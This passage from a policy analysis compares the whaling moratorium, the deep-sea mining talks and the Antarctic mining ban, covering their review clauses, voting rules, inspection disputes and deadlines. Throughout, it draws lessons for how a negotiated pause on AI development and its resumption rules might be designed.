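The review clause was part of a bargain with three governments that had no whaling industry but hesitated to support a ban. West Germany and Oman thought a ban might conflict with the convention, which requires the Commission to base its decisions on scientific findings. The Netherlands feared that the whaling countries would leave. The sponsors added the promise of a review, delayed the start by three years instead of two, and agreed to abstain while the whaling countries voted themselves higher limits for the seasons before the ban began. The limits for 1983 totaled roughly 12,000 whales, only about 2,000 fewer than the year before. All three governments then voted for the proposal.

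The promise did not persuade the main whaling countries. Before the vote, Japan's commissioner called the proposal a "total moratorium" in substance. Under the convention, a decision does not bind a member that objects to it within 90 days, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected.

*The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) gives the whaling countries' side. Morishita, a Japanese fisheries scientist and official who later chaired the Commission, collects statements in which supporters described the pause as temporary. Britain said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Spain, which voted for the proposal, called it a temporary interruption. But Britain wanted satisfactory killing methods as well as safe numbers before whaling resumed, and the American delegation went to the 1982 meeting seeking an indefinite moratorium.

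Governments with different aims could vote for the same paragraph because some read it as a pause and others as the end of whaling. A promise to review an AI pause could attract signatures in the same way, and the parties would discover their disagreement when the review was due.

### How the catch-limit procedure works

The scientists needed a new method because the old one relied on estimates that were often badly wrong. In 1982, for example, most of the Scientific Committee concluded that earlier figures had overstated Peru's stock of Bryde's whales by a factor of two to six. The committee spent about eight years on a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, and completed its core in 1992.

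The core of the procedure is a formula called the Catch Limit Algorithm. Scientists enter past catches from a whale stock and estimates of its current size, with their margins of error. A simple population model then estimates how large the stock was before whaling and what share of it remains. If less than 54 per cent remains, the catch limit is zero. Above that level, the procedure permits a catch low enough for the stock to grow to more than 70 per cent of its original size, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. The limit is lower when the estimates are less certain.

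The catch history matters as much as the count. Suppose surveys find 50,000 whales and reported catches imply an original stock of 80,000. About 63 per cent of the stock remains, so some hunting is allowed. If whalers concealed some catches and the original stock was 100,000, only 50 per cent remains and the limit should be zero. A country could therefore gain by having under-reported its catches. In 1982 the Seychelles accused some countries of withholding or falsifying data, and the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) called for a thorough investigation of past records.

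The scientists tested the procedure in simulations because testing it on real whales would have taken decades and could have harmed the stocks. A computer creates a whale stock of known size, then generates survey results and catch records that contain errors. The procedure calculates a catch limit from this faulty data, the computer removes that many whales from the stock, and the cycle repeats. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) describes how scientists adjusted the formula to leave a chosen share of the stock after 100 years of simulated management.

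The scientists also tested whether the procedure still protected the stock under different assumptions. They varied the population dynamics and the errors in the data, as Hammond and Donovan describe, and allowed for environmental disasters that killed many whales. The resulting procedure was very cautious. Morishita quotes Doug Butterworth, a fisheries expert on the committee, as saying that almost all fisheries would have to close if governments applied the same procedure to fish.

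The whale scientists had found a way to make decisions without first removing the uncertainty. A later body for AI might likewise test a rule for raising the compute limit against many assumptions about what new models could do. But biologists know roughly how whale populations grow and shrink, while nobody has a comparable model of how dangerous abilities emerge in AI systems. Simulations that tested the rule against the wrong kinds of failure would give false confidence.

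### The scientists finish and their chair resigns

In 1992 the Scientific Committee unanimously recommended a draft of the procedure, and the Commission accepted it. The committee presented the completed work, again unanimously, at the Commission's 1993 meeting in Kyoto, but the Commission did not adopt it.

Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired the committee, resigned that month. In a letter that Morishita reprints, Hammond wrote that the Commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science" and asked what use a scientific committee was if members treated its unanimous advice with contempt. The majority had refused to adopt the procedure, but Hammond told The Independent that adopting it would not have committed the Commission to end the moratorium. Members would still have had to settle how to kill whales humanely and how to keep fleets within their limits.

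The British government measured success differently. Three days after the Kyoto meeting ended, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told Parliament that Britain had reached all its key objectives. The first, he said, was that the moratorium remained in place despite pressure from Norway and Japan (Hansard, 1993).

In 1994 the Commission accepted and endorsed the procedure for reopening abundant stocks to whaling. By then the Scientific Committee was satisfied that it had dealt with the concerns raised in a review by an American agency, the National Marine Fisheries Service. In the same year, however, the Commission declared the Southern Ocean a sanctuary and prohibited commercial whaling there regardless of how many whales there were. This closed the waters where whalers had caught the most. Southern Hemisphere minkes had made up more than half of the permitted commercial catch for 1983.

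### Thirteen years of talks on inspection

The 1994 resolution also required further steps before anyone could use the procedure, including agreement on inspectors and observers. The International Whaling Commission reasoned in *The 'moratorium'* that a safe limit is of little use if whalers exceed it. This concern was reasonable, since Spanish whalers had filled their 1981 fin whale quota only by illegally taking 77 undersized whales, according to the French delegation.

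A working group began negotiations in 1994. In October 2002, 37 of the 49 member governments held a special meeting on the unresolved issues, including how to verify catches, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners’ meeting* (2002). Morishita counts more than 40 meetings over more than ten years before the talks effectively broke down in 2005. By 2007 the Commission had acknowledged that it had reached an impasse.

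Opponents of whaling blamed the whaling countries for resisting international observers on ships and refusing to pay for enforcement. Morishita, who negotiated for the whaling countries, says that whenever they accepted one condition, their opponents proposed another. Both accounts may be partly true. A government that wants good inspection and one that wants no whaling can make the same demand, and outsiders can't easily tell their motives apart.

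Inspection would be at least as important in an AI agreement, because a concealed training run could do more harm than an illegal whale hunt. Its importance would also make it a convenient reason to postpone resumption. The parties could limit this problem by agreeing on the inspection system before the pause starts, since they would need much of it anyway to enforce the compute limit.

In 2010 the Commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year compromise. The moratorium would formally remain, but Japan, Norway and Iceland could catch a reduced number of whales under the Commission's control. Japan had agreed to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 over the decade. The talks failed, and Japan said a main obstacle was the demand that it stop all Antarctic whaling by a set date. Morishita argues that governments opposed to whaling faced criticism at home if they compromised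 and lost almost nothing if they didn't. They chose the existing situation, with its uncontrolled catches, over an agreement that might have saved more whales.

### Three quarters of the votes

Catch limits are part of the Schedule, so changing them takes three quarters of the votes cast for or against. In 1982 the proposal for zero limits passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. It needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. If two of the abstaining countries had voted no, it would have failed.

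Japan made its last major attempt to change the limits in September 2018. Its proposal covered stocks the Scientific Committee considered healthy, and would also have let a simple majority amend the Schedule in future. Members rejected it by 41 votes to 27, with 2 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). Japan needed 51 of the 68 votes. The Commission then had 89 members, 16 of which could not vote because they had not paid their contributions. Even if all 19 members missing from the count had voted with Japan, it would have had 46 of 87 votes and needed 66.

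The table compares this defeat with three other votes on commercial whaling. The 2006 and 2024 votes were on non-binding resolutions, which need only a simple majority, so the last two columns show what supporters of whaling would have needed to change the limits.

| Vote | Against whaling | For whaling | Three quarters | Supporters of whaling short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982: zero catch limits | 25 | 7 | 24 | 17 |
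| 2006: moratorium "no longer necessary" | 32 | 33 | 49 | 16 |
| 2018: Japan's proposal | 41 | 27 | 51 | 24 |
| 2024: support for the moratorium | 37 | 12 | 37 | 25 |

In 2006 supporters of whaling won by one vote, as Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* reported. They had a majority for the view that the moratorium was unnecessary but were 16 votes short of ending it. In 2018 opponents of whaling had the majority, but their 41 votes would have been too few to adopt the moratorium if it had not already existed. The 1982 decision therefore remained in force through years when neither side had the votes to adopt or repeal it.

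The three-quarters rule can also block proposals from opponents of whaling. In 2018 they proposed a sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which won a majority of 39 votes to 25 but fell nine votes short of three-quarters. At the same meeting, members voted 58 to 7 to approve new rules for whaling by indigenous communities. A demanding voting rule allows some changes, but it leaves the default in place wherever members disagree about the purpose of the organisation.

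### New members and a new purpose

The convention's stated purpose is to conserve whale stocks and "thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Through the 1970s the Commission had around 20 members, of which eight to ten supported whaling. Six votes out of 20 could block a proposal, so opponents of whaling could not win a vote. Between 1980 and 1982, 18 more countries joined, most of them opposed to whaling, and the supporters of whaling no longer had enough votes to block a proposal.

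Any government can join the whaling treaty by notifying the United States, which keeps it, and the existing members can't refuse. A new member has the same vote as Japan, even if it has no whaling industry or coast. Open membership later helped the pro-whaling side too, and contributed to the narrow result of 2006.

Influence in the Commission moved away from the industry and towards governments whose voters disliked whaling, whereas critics of a later body for AI usually worry that companies would capture it. Whether the Commission was captured depends on how one understands its purpose, because its members didn't rewrite the 1946 text but increasingly used the organisation for other work. They set up a Conservation Committee, which first met in 2004, and took on problems such as whales being hit by ships or caught in fishing gear.

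The parties to an AI pause could prevent this kind of recruitment by closing the membership or requiring existing members to approve new ones, but they could not stop governments from changing their minds.

### Three ways out

Norway's 1982 objection still stands, so the moratorium doesn't bind Norway. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Aldrin and colleagues note that Norway used the Commission's algorithm to manage its minke hunt. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, says that Norway has since abandoned the Commission's scientific requirements for setting quotas, and that more than 11,800 minkes have been killed since 1993.

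Iceland voted against the moratorium but did not object in time, so it was bound. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e) that gave it the exemption it had missed. Some members refused to recognise the reservation. According to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002), Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the inspection talks were making progress. The talks stalled, and Iceland resumed whaling in 2006. Unlike paragraph 10(e), Iceland's reservation attached a consequence to a lack of progress.

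Japan later withdrew its objection. American law gave it a reason to, because a country that undermined the Commission's decisions could lose at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters. Japan then hunted under an exception for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme killed more whales than the research justified, and Japan began a new programme the following year. After the defeat in 2018, Japan said it would reconsider its membership. It left in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group.

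Japan's departure also made new limits less likely, because when dissatisfied members leave, those who prefer the default have a larger share of the remaining votes. Without Japan's vote, the 2018 proposal would have had 26 supporters and fallen 25 votes short instead of 24.

The moratorium could survive these exits because one country's hunt doesn't force others to resume theirs. A compute limit would probably not survive if the United States or China left. Opponents of resumption in an AI council would therefore have more reason to compromise than opponents of whaling had, provided they believed that countries that wanted to resume would leave.

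### The Hobart meeting of 2026

The Commission last met from 27 September to 2 October 2026 in Hobart, Australia, 40 years after the moratorium took effect. Antigua and Barbuda, with four co-sponsors, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that included a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again. Governments have argued about it since the 1990s, as taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) notes.

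### A broken promise or a change of mind

Morishita reads paragraph 10(e) as a plan for resuming whaling, in which members would suspend the hunt, assess the stocks and then set new limits. The scientists did the work it required. On this reading, the majority broke its promise by keeping the limits at zero for reasons unrelated to whale numbers. Hammond's resignation supports the complaint about how the Commission treated its scientists, especially since Hammond came from a country that opposed whaling.

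The text supports the complaint less well, because members promised only to consider new limits. New Zealand argued in 2018 that the Commission had set catch limits, and that they were zero. A letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission. Scientists can estimate how many whales hunters could take without depleting a stock, but those estimates can't settle whether people should kill whales at all. Japan wasn't misled either, since its commissioner had described the moratorium's likely effect before the vote.

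Supporters of the moratorium also point to its results. Humane Society International says commercial whalers killed almost 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and it quotes a fellow campaigner as saying that the ban saved the great whales from certain extinction. *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (The Queenslander, 2026) reported that about 50,000 humpbacks were migrating to Antarctica in 2026. The moratorium accounts for only part of the humpbacks' recovery, because the Commission had already stopped commercial hunting of them in the 1960s.

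The new procedure would also have kept catch limits for badly depleted stocks at zero, so compared with a well-enforced version of it, the moratorium mainly protected abundant stocks such as minkes. The moratorium may have protected much more than a poorly enforced procedure would have, because inspectors can detect a forbidden hunt more easily than a few extra whales in a permitted one.

The members could have avoided the dispute by writing a different default, such as letting limits that the Scientific Committee recommended unanimously take effect unless three quarters of the members voted against them. The 41 opponents of Japan's proposal in 2018 would then have been ten votes short of stopping it, and whaling would have resumed against the wishes of most members. The governments that wanted to end whaling are unlikely to have accepted such a clause in 1982, and the moratorium's sponsors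 had only one vote to spare.

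## Deep-sea mining: a deadline for rules that passed without them

The deep seabed holds nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, much of it in potato-sized lumps called polymetallic nodules. In 1969 the United Nations General Assembly declared that nobody should exploit these minerals outside national waters until an international regime existed. Governments later created an organisation to write the mining rules, and in 1994 they gave it a deadline that a single state could trigger. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, triggered it in 2021. The deadline passed two years later without rules, and negotiators still had not finished them at the end of 2026.

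The members of the whaling commission promised only to consider new catch limits. The seabed treaty goes further and specifies what should happen to a mining application if the rules are late.

### A moratorium that the main powers opposed

The UN General Assembly (1969) declared in a resolution of 15 December 1969 that, until an international regime was in place, states and persons were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" of the deep seabed and nobody was to recognise any claim to it. The resolution set no date and gave few details of the regime, which a UN committee was still discussing.

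The UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) records the vote as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Japan all voted against. The opponents included most of the countries that might soon have had the technology to mine, and such a resolution does not bind states that reject it. Nobody began commercial mining in the following years, mainly because the technology was immature and metal from land was cheaper.

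A year later the UN General Assembly (1970) adopted a declaration of principles acknowledging that existing law had no substantive rules for exploiting the seabed. The declaration called the seabed the common heritage of mankind, and no state voted against it. The industrial countries could accept a principle whose meaning a later treaty would settle more easily than a ban that lasted until that treaty existed.

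### Rewriting the treaty for the states that stayed out

Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) created the International Seabed Authority to control mining beyond national waters. The United States refused to sign the convention because President Reagan objected to, among other things, its limits on production and the compulsory transfer of mining technology.

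Reagan also objected to terms that nobody had written yet. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If it could not agree within five years, three quarters of the parties could amend the system for everyone. A country that had invested in seabed mining might then have to follow rules it had rejected.

By the early 1990s the convention was close to entering into force with hardly any industrialized countries as members. To bring them in, governments negotiated a second treaty, the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), which prevails where the two conflict. The agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology and the power to impose amendments after the review. It also gave large consumers of metals and large investors in seabed mining their own voting groups.

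Britain, Germany and Japan then joined, but the United States never did. In July 2026 the members elected Italy to the Authority's Council on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). To attract a leading AI state, the negotiators of an AI pause might likewise weaken the later body's powers, and those concessions could remain in the treaty even if that state stayed out.

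The Authority, based in Jamaica, now has more than 170 members. All of them sit in its Assembly, but the 36-member Council does most of the work on the mining rules. A Legal and Technical Commission of 41 experts reviews applications and advises the Council.

### How the two-year rule works

The rule is in paragraph 15 of the first section of the 1994 agreement's annex. It has three steps:

1. A state may ask the Council to complete the rules if one of its companies intends to apply for permission to mine.
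2. The Council must then adopt the rules within two years.
3. If it has not completed them by then and an application is pending, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan. It must base its decision on the treaties' general provisions and any rules it has provisionally adopted.

Mining companies and their governments had reason to want such a rule, because without it the Council could block seabed mining indefinitely by never finishing its regulations. The whaling commission kept commercial whaling from resuming in much the same way, by leaving its inspection rules unfinished.

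The voting rules make the deadline more powerful than it looks:

| Decision by the Council | Votes needed | Result if the members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the mining rules | Consensus, so one objection is enough to stop them | No rules |
| Reject a plan that the Commission recommends | Two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each of four voting groups | The plan counts as approved, normally after 60 days |
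| Approve a plan that the Commission does not recommend | Two-thirds of the votes, without a majority against in any group | No approval |

Three of the four voting groups have only four members each, so two supporters in one such group could save a plan the Commission had recommended, even if the other 34 Council members voted to reject it.

A state that wants no mining can therefore easily block the rules, but blocking them may not keep the seabed closed after the deadline. This gives such a state a reason to compromise before then. The deadline also weakens the position of states that want strict rules, because a company may do better by waiting for it to pass and applying under the treaties' vaguer general provisions.

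### Nauru starts the clock

A private company can get a contract from the Authority only if a member state sponsors it. Nauru sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. In June 2021 Nauru's president notified the Authority that NORI intended to apply to mine. The two years ran from 9 July, so one company and one small government had set the timetable for the whole organisation.

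As the deadline approached, members disagreed about what the Council would have to do. In a paper for the talks, Nauru (2023) lists the disputed questions, such as whether the Council could reject a plan after considering it, or postpone consideration until certain conditions were met. The meaning of "elaboration" was also in question. The treaty requires the Council to complete the "adoption" of the rules within two years, but attaches the consequence to a failure to complete their "elaboration". A lawyer could argue that a finished draft would be enough to avoid that consequence, even if members had not adopted it.

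Nauru answered that "shall" creates a duty. In a further submission, Nauru (2023) argued that nothing in the convention, the 1994 agreement or general international law allowed the Council to put off an application. Opponents replied that the word "consider" would be pointless if approval were automatic, and that the Council also had a duty to protect the marine environment.

Nauru had the better argument about delay, because a deadline does little if the Council can postpone the consequence until it has finished its work. The argument for automatic approval is weaker. Even with complete rules, the Council can reject a plan if enough members vote to do so, and it would be odd if a company had a better chance of approval before the rules were complete. Nauru also accepted that the agreement's ordinary voting procedure applied, which includes a way to reject a plan. The treaty doesn't explain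 what "provisional" approval would allow. A company might be able to start mining, or it might have to wait for the final rules before investing more money.

IISD (2023), a research institute that follows the talks, reported that the Council adopted a decision in March 2023 on how to interpret the two-year rule. The decision did not settle the dispute. In July, after the deadline had passed, the Council said that commercial mining should not begin without rules. It aimed to finish them in 2025 and said it would discuss the meaning of the two-year rule again if an application arrived before then.

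### What the deadline changed

NORI never filed the application that Nauru had announced, so nobody has tested the rule. Missing the deadline mattered only if an application was pending, and NORI would have had to spend heavily on one without knowing whether approval would be worth anything. In April 2025 The Metals Company applied to the American government instead.

The deadline did speed up the drafting. Bottollier-Depois (2025) reported in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* that by July 2025 the Council had finished reading 107 draft regulations line by line but was still far from agreement. A year later members were working on a third revision of the combined text. They had made progress on test mining and regional environmental plans, among other subjects, but had not settled the division of revenue, the cost of environmental damage or the rights of coastal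 states.

The deadline also helped opponents of mining organise, because it turned a distant technical question into a choice that governments might soon have to make in public. Palau, Fiji and Samoa began an alliance for a moratorium in 2022, a year after Nauru's request, and by July 2026 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 46 countries supporting a moratorium or a precautionary pause. A deadline in an AI pause could also bring in governments and campaigners who had ignored the talks, and they might make agreement harder.

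Further delay has also slowed the scientific work. The Commission's chair reported in July 2026 that many companies were spending much less on exploration than they had projected, and that they blamed the lack of mining rules. Those companies collect much of the environmental data that the Authority needs to write the rules. They have less reason to do this research while there are no rules, but many governments will not accept rules without it. Hart and Moore's chef similarly held back because she could not count on a return. AI companies might also cut back on safety research during a pause if they did not know what results would count towards ending it.

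### Charges that the Authority serves the mining companies

The convention requires the Authority to develop the seabed's minerals for the benefit of humankind and to protect the ocean from the effects of mining. The Authority would collect payments from the mines it regulates, and its commercial arm, the Enterprise, is also supposed to mine, possibly in joint ventures with the companies. Critics argue that the Authority has too much to gain from mining to judge fairly whether it is safe. Supporters can answer that the states that negotiated the convention chose to combine these roles openly, so that poorer countries would share in the proceeds.

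Some members have a financial interest in delay. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited an economic report estimating that seabed mining could cost mines on land $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn. Members also want a fund to compensate developing countries for such losses. Spain and Russia said the commission responsible for this problem should exist before the Council considers the first mining plan, but in July 2026 the Council again failed to agree on how to elect it. Requiring another new institution before mining can begin creates another opportunity for delay, whatever the motives of the states that ask for it.

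The most specific accusations concerned the secretariat. The New York Times reported in 2022 that, starting in 2007, the secretariat had given mining executives data on valuable areas reserved for developing countries. The business that became The Metals Company later obtained rights to some of these areas through partnerships with small island states. The Authority denied acting improperly. In 2023 a German government official accused Michael Lodge, who led the secretariat from 2017 to 2024, of taking sides in the Council's debate over the first mining application. Lodge rejected the accusation.

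If the report about the data is right, this was a more direct kind of capture than the reliance on companies' information that Aghion and Tirole modelled. Both kinds may have occurred. Even without breaking any rule, the secretariat could have helped one company because it saw its purpose as getting mining started.

When Lodge stood for a third term in 2024, the Assembly instead elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34. The members could replace the head of the secretariat without rewriting the treaty, but Lodge had already held the post for eight years, including all of Nauru's two-year period.

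Under Carvalho, the secretariat has clashed openly with some of the companies. At the Council's request, it wrote to all 21 exploration contractors in January 2026 to ask about possible breaches of their obligations, including the duty to respect the Authority's control of the seabed. All replied that they had nothing to report, and two called the request unlawful. NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, then took the Authority to the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. This was the chamber's first contentious case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

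The two companies wanted the chamber to suspend the inquiry. In July the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to explain the procedure behind it. The chamber has not yet decided the main dispute.

Complaints about secrecy have continued since the leadership changed. In the last hour of its July 2026 session, the Council approved several decisions that members had discussed only behind closed doors. One observer called the "normalization of closed-door meetings" a serious concern, and the Council's president acknowledged that there were lessons to learn about how it ran its meetings. Members also questioned the secretariat's spending and appointments, and asked about 19 legal cases involving former staff. Carvalho replied that the secretariat had not reclassified any permanent post without the Assembly's approval and had stayed within its limits on moving money. She also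 pointed to the independent audit. These complaints are about how the Authority is run and are not evidence that mining companies control it.

### The American route around the Authority

The United States has never accepted that it needs the Authority's permission to mine. In 1982 its delegation called the convention's mining regime "purely contractual in character", meaning that it applied only to countries that joined. *The United States Clarifies its Position* says the government has since repeated this view. According to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. can mine the deep seabed without ratifying UNCLOS*, American law allows companies to mine the international seabed if the United States claims no sovereignty there and respects the rights of others to mine.

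Congress had passed the necessary law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, in 1980. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued a few exploration licences under it in the 1980s, but no commercial mining followed. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up licensing, including for areas beyond national waters. The Metals Company had announced a month earlier, while the Council was meeting in Jamaica, that it planned to apply. Carvalho responded that mining without the Authority's permission "would constitute a violation of international law".

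The other side's legal case depends on the claim that the common heritage principle has become customary law, which binds even countries outside the treaty. The United States opposed the 1969 moratorium and has objected to the Authority's exclusive control ever since, so it is harder to show that the country accepted such a custom. In July 2026 the secretariat suggested asking the tribunal's seabed chamber for an advisory opinion, including on whether the ban on appropriating the seabed is customary law. China and Russia supported the idea, although the Soviet Union had voted against the moratorium. Other members wanted to work on the questions first, and the Assembly put off the decision until 2027.

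The Authority has also struggled to pressure the company. Greenpeace argued that exploration data NORI gathered under its contract with the Authority had helped its parent company apply to the United States. The Council nevertheless extended NORI's contract that month. Governments stressed that this was "not a sign of approval" for the company's conduct, according to PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026). A refusal before the inquiry had finished could have weakened the Authority's position in court. But the extension also let the company keep its rights under the Authority's system while it sought a licence from the United States.

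Both sides in the Council have used the American plans to support what they already wanted. China said that completing the rules would be the most effective response to unilateral mining, while the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of conservation groups, called for a moratorium. The plans have also put the Enterprise's future at risk, because applications made outside the Authority overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed reserved for the Enterprise.

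Members of the Authority may be able to make American mining less profitable. The convention forbids them from recognising rights to minerals mined outside its rules, so the metal might be harder to sell or refine abroad. Members of an AI pause would have less influence of this kind, because a state outside the agreement could use a more capable model at home, for military planning or further AI research, without needing a foreign buyer.

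### What companies had permission to do at the end of 2026

The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026). As of August, it had never authorised commercial mining (RIFS, *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*, 2026). Companies have raised nodules from the international seabed only in tests.

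The American applications were further along than any before the Authority. In June NOAA found that an exploration application from another company, Deep Sea Minerals, was in "substantial compliance" with its requirements (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA later certified The Metals Company's exploration application. Conservation groups challenged that certification in court on 30 September because NOAA had not published the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

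Certification is only a step towards a licence. The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The exploration leases that the Trump administration awarded later that month do not affect the Authority, because they cover American waters. A company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

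The Council will continue negotiating the mining rules in 2027. The 46 countries that want a moratorium or pause make up just over a quarter of the Authority's members, too few to impose one. But because the Council adopts rules by consensus, a single member can prevent the rules from taking effect. Mexico, which supports a moratorium, will hold a Council seat from January 2027. If it or another member blocked the rules, a company could still apply under the two-year rule, and the Council would have to decide what "consider and provisionally approve" means.

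## Antarctic mining and Arctic fishing: bans tied to rules that do not yet exist

The Madrid Protocol of 1991 bans mining in Antarctica, and a 2018 agreement keeps commercial fishing out of the international waters around the North Pole. Neither industry existed in either place when states signed the treaties. Under both treaties, the industry can start only once rules for managing it are in force, and no such rules are in force yet. A delay in making the rules therefore prolongs the ban, whereas a delay in making rules for the deep seabed might allow a company to start mining there. The two treaties differ in how easily one state can end the ban.

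### Restraint while states negotiated

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 to keep the continent peaceful and open to science. Their negotiators discussed minerals but thought it too early to regulate them. The issue came up again in 1970, when prospecting companies asked about searching the surrounding ocean, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the Antarctic Treaty Handbook. The Consultative Parties, the states that make decisions under the treaty, asked scientists for advice. The scientists concluded that the risks of mining were great but did not justify ruling it out from the start.

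In 1977 the Consultative Parties urged their own nationals and other states not to explore for or extract minerals "while making progress towards the timely adoption of an agreed regime". They tied this restraint to continuing talks and did not forbid mining. In 1981 they agreed to negotiate a minerals treaty, and they finished it in June 1988, 18 years after the companies' inquiry. The restraint held throughout, though no company had a mine ready to open.

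### How the 1988 convention would have opened Antarctica

The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) set tests for mining that institutions created later would apply. Nobody could mine until these institutions had judged that the project would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife or climate, that safe technology was available, and that people could monitor the effects and respond to accidents. The convention did not define "significant", so the institutions would have written much of the standard themselves.

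A company would have needed approval in two stages:

1. A state asks a new Commission to open an area for a particular mineral. Experts assess the request, and the area opens only if no Commission member objects.
2. A committee for that area considers the company's plan. Four of its ten members are states that claim territory in Antarctica, and six are states that do not. Approval takes two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group.

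Any Commission member could keep an area closed to mining. Once an area was open, stopping a mine would have taken at least two of the four claimants on the committee that issued permits, or three of its other six members, if everyone voted. The Commission could ask the committee to reconsider a permit but could not overturn it. The government sponsoring an application was entitled to a seat on the committee, so it could vote on its own company's plan.

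The convention itself left the rules on liability for environmental damage to a separate, later protocol. No state could apply for a permit until that protocol was in force, and the Commission had to adopt it by consensus. A single member could therefore have kept all of Antarctica closed to mining by refusing to agree on liability.

Such a delay could easily have lasted decades. The Madrid Protocol also promised liability rules, and its parties took until 2005 to finish an annex on liability for environmental emergencies. The annex has still not entered into force, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol*. It covers accidents in research and tourism, and liability for these is probably easier to agree on than liability for mining accidents.

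### Why Australia and France ended it

The convention could enter into force only if 16 Consultative Parties ratified it, including every state needed to fill its committees for all parts of Antarctica. In practice, all seven states with territorial claims had to join. On 22 May 1989 Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, announced that Australia would not sign. France also refused, and in August Hawke and the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, began a joint campaign for a ban on mining.

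Their refusal in effect vetoed the convention, Malthus reported at the time in *Ice convention ‘closes a gap’*. The head of the American polar research programme called the opposition "very unexpected". Nineteen states had signed the convention, but none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

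Australia had played a key role in the negotiations. Blay and Tsamenyi (1990), in *Australia and the Convention for the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, looked for environmental and economic reasons for Australia's change of mind. Hawke and Rocard themselves said that mining was incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment.

Australia could have joined the convention and still prevented mining, because as a Commission member it could have vetoed the opening of any area. But it would have had to use that veto every time a state made a request, whereas a ban requires no further action from opponents of mining. A later Australian government might also have chosen not to use the veto. Prospecting would have needed no approval, only nine months' notice.

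The collapse shows that a government can help write rules for six years and then refuse to accept them. Resumption rules for AI would carry the same risk if every major state had to ratify them. In Antarctica, the refusal led to a stricter ban, since no state was ready to mine. But under Finke's plan, a state that refused the proposed conditions could let the pause lapse.

### The ban, clause by clause

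The Consultative Parties negotiated the replacement in four sessions over less than a year. On 4 October 1991 they adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol. It entered into force in January 1998. Article 7 reads: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

Article 25 of the Protocol lays down how states can change this:

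- **Paragraph 1:** The Consultative Parties can amend the Protocol at any time if they are unanimous.
- **Paragraph 2:** Once the Protocol has been in force for 50 years, which will be in January 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review it.
- **Paragraph 3:** The conference can adopt a change by a majority of the parties. The majority must include three quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. There were 26 of these, so at least 20 must agree.
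- **Paragraph 4:** The change enters into force only after three quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26.
- **Paragraph 5(a):** The mining ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force. The regime must include "an agreed means for determining whether, and if so, under which conditions" mining would be acceptable, and it must protect the positions of states with and without territorial claims. Any proposal at a review conference to change Article 7 must contain such a regime.
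- **Paragraph 5(b):** If a change that the conference has adopted is not in force within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving. Its departure takes effect two years later.

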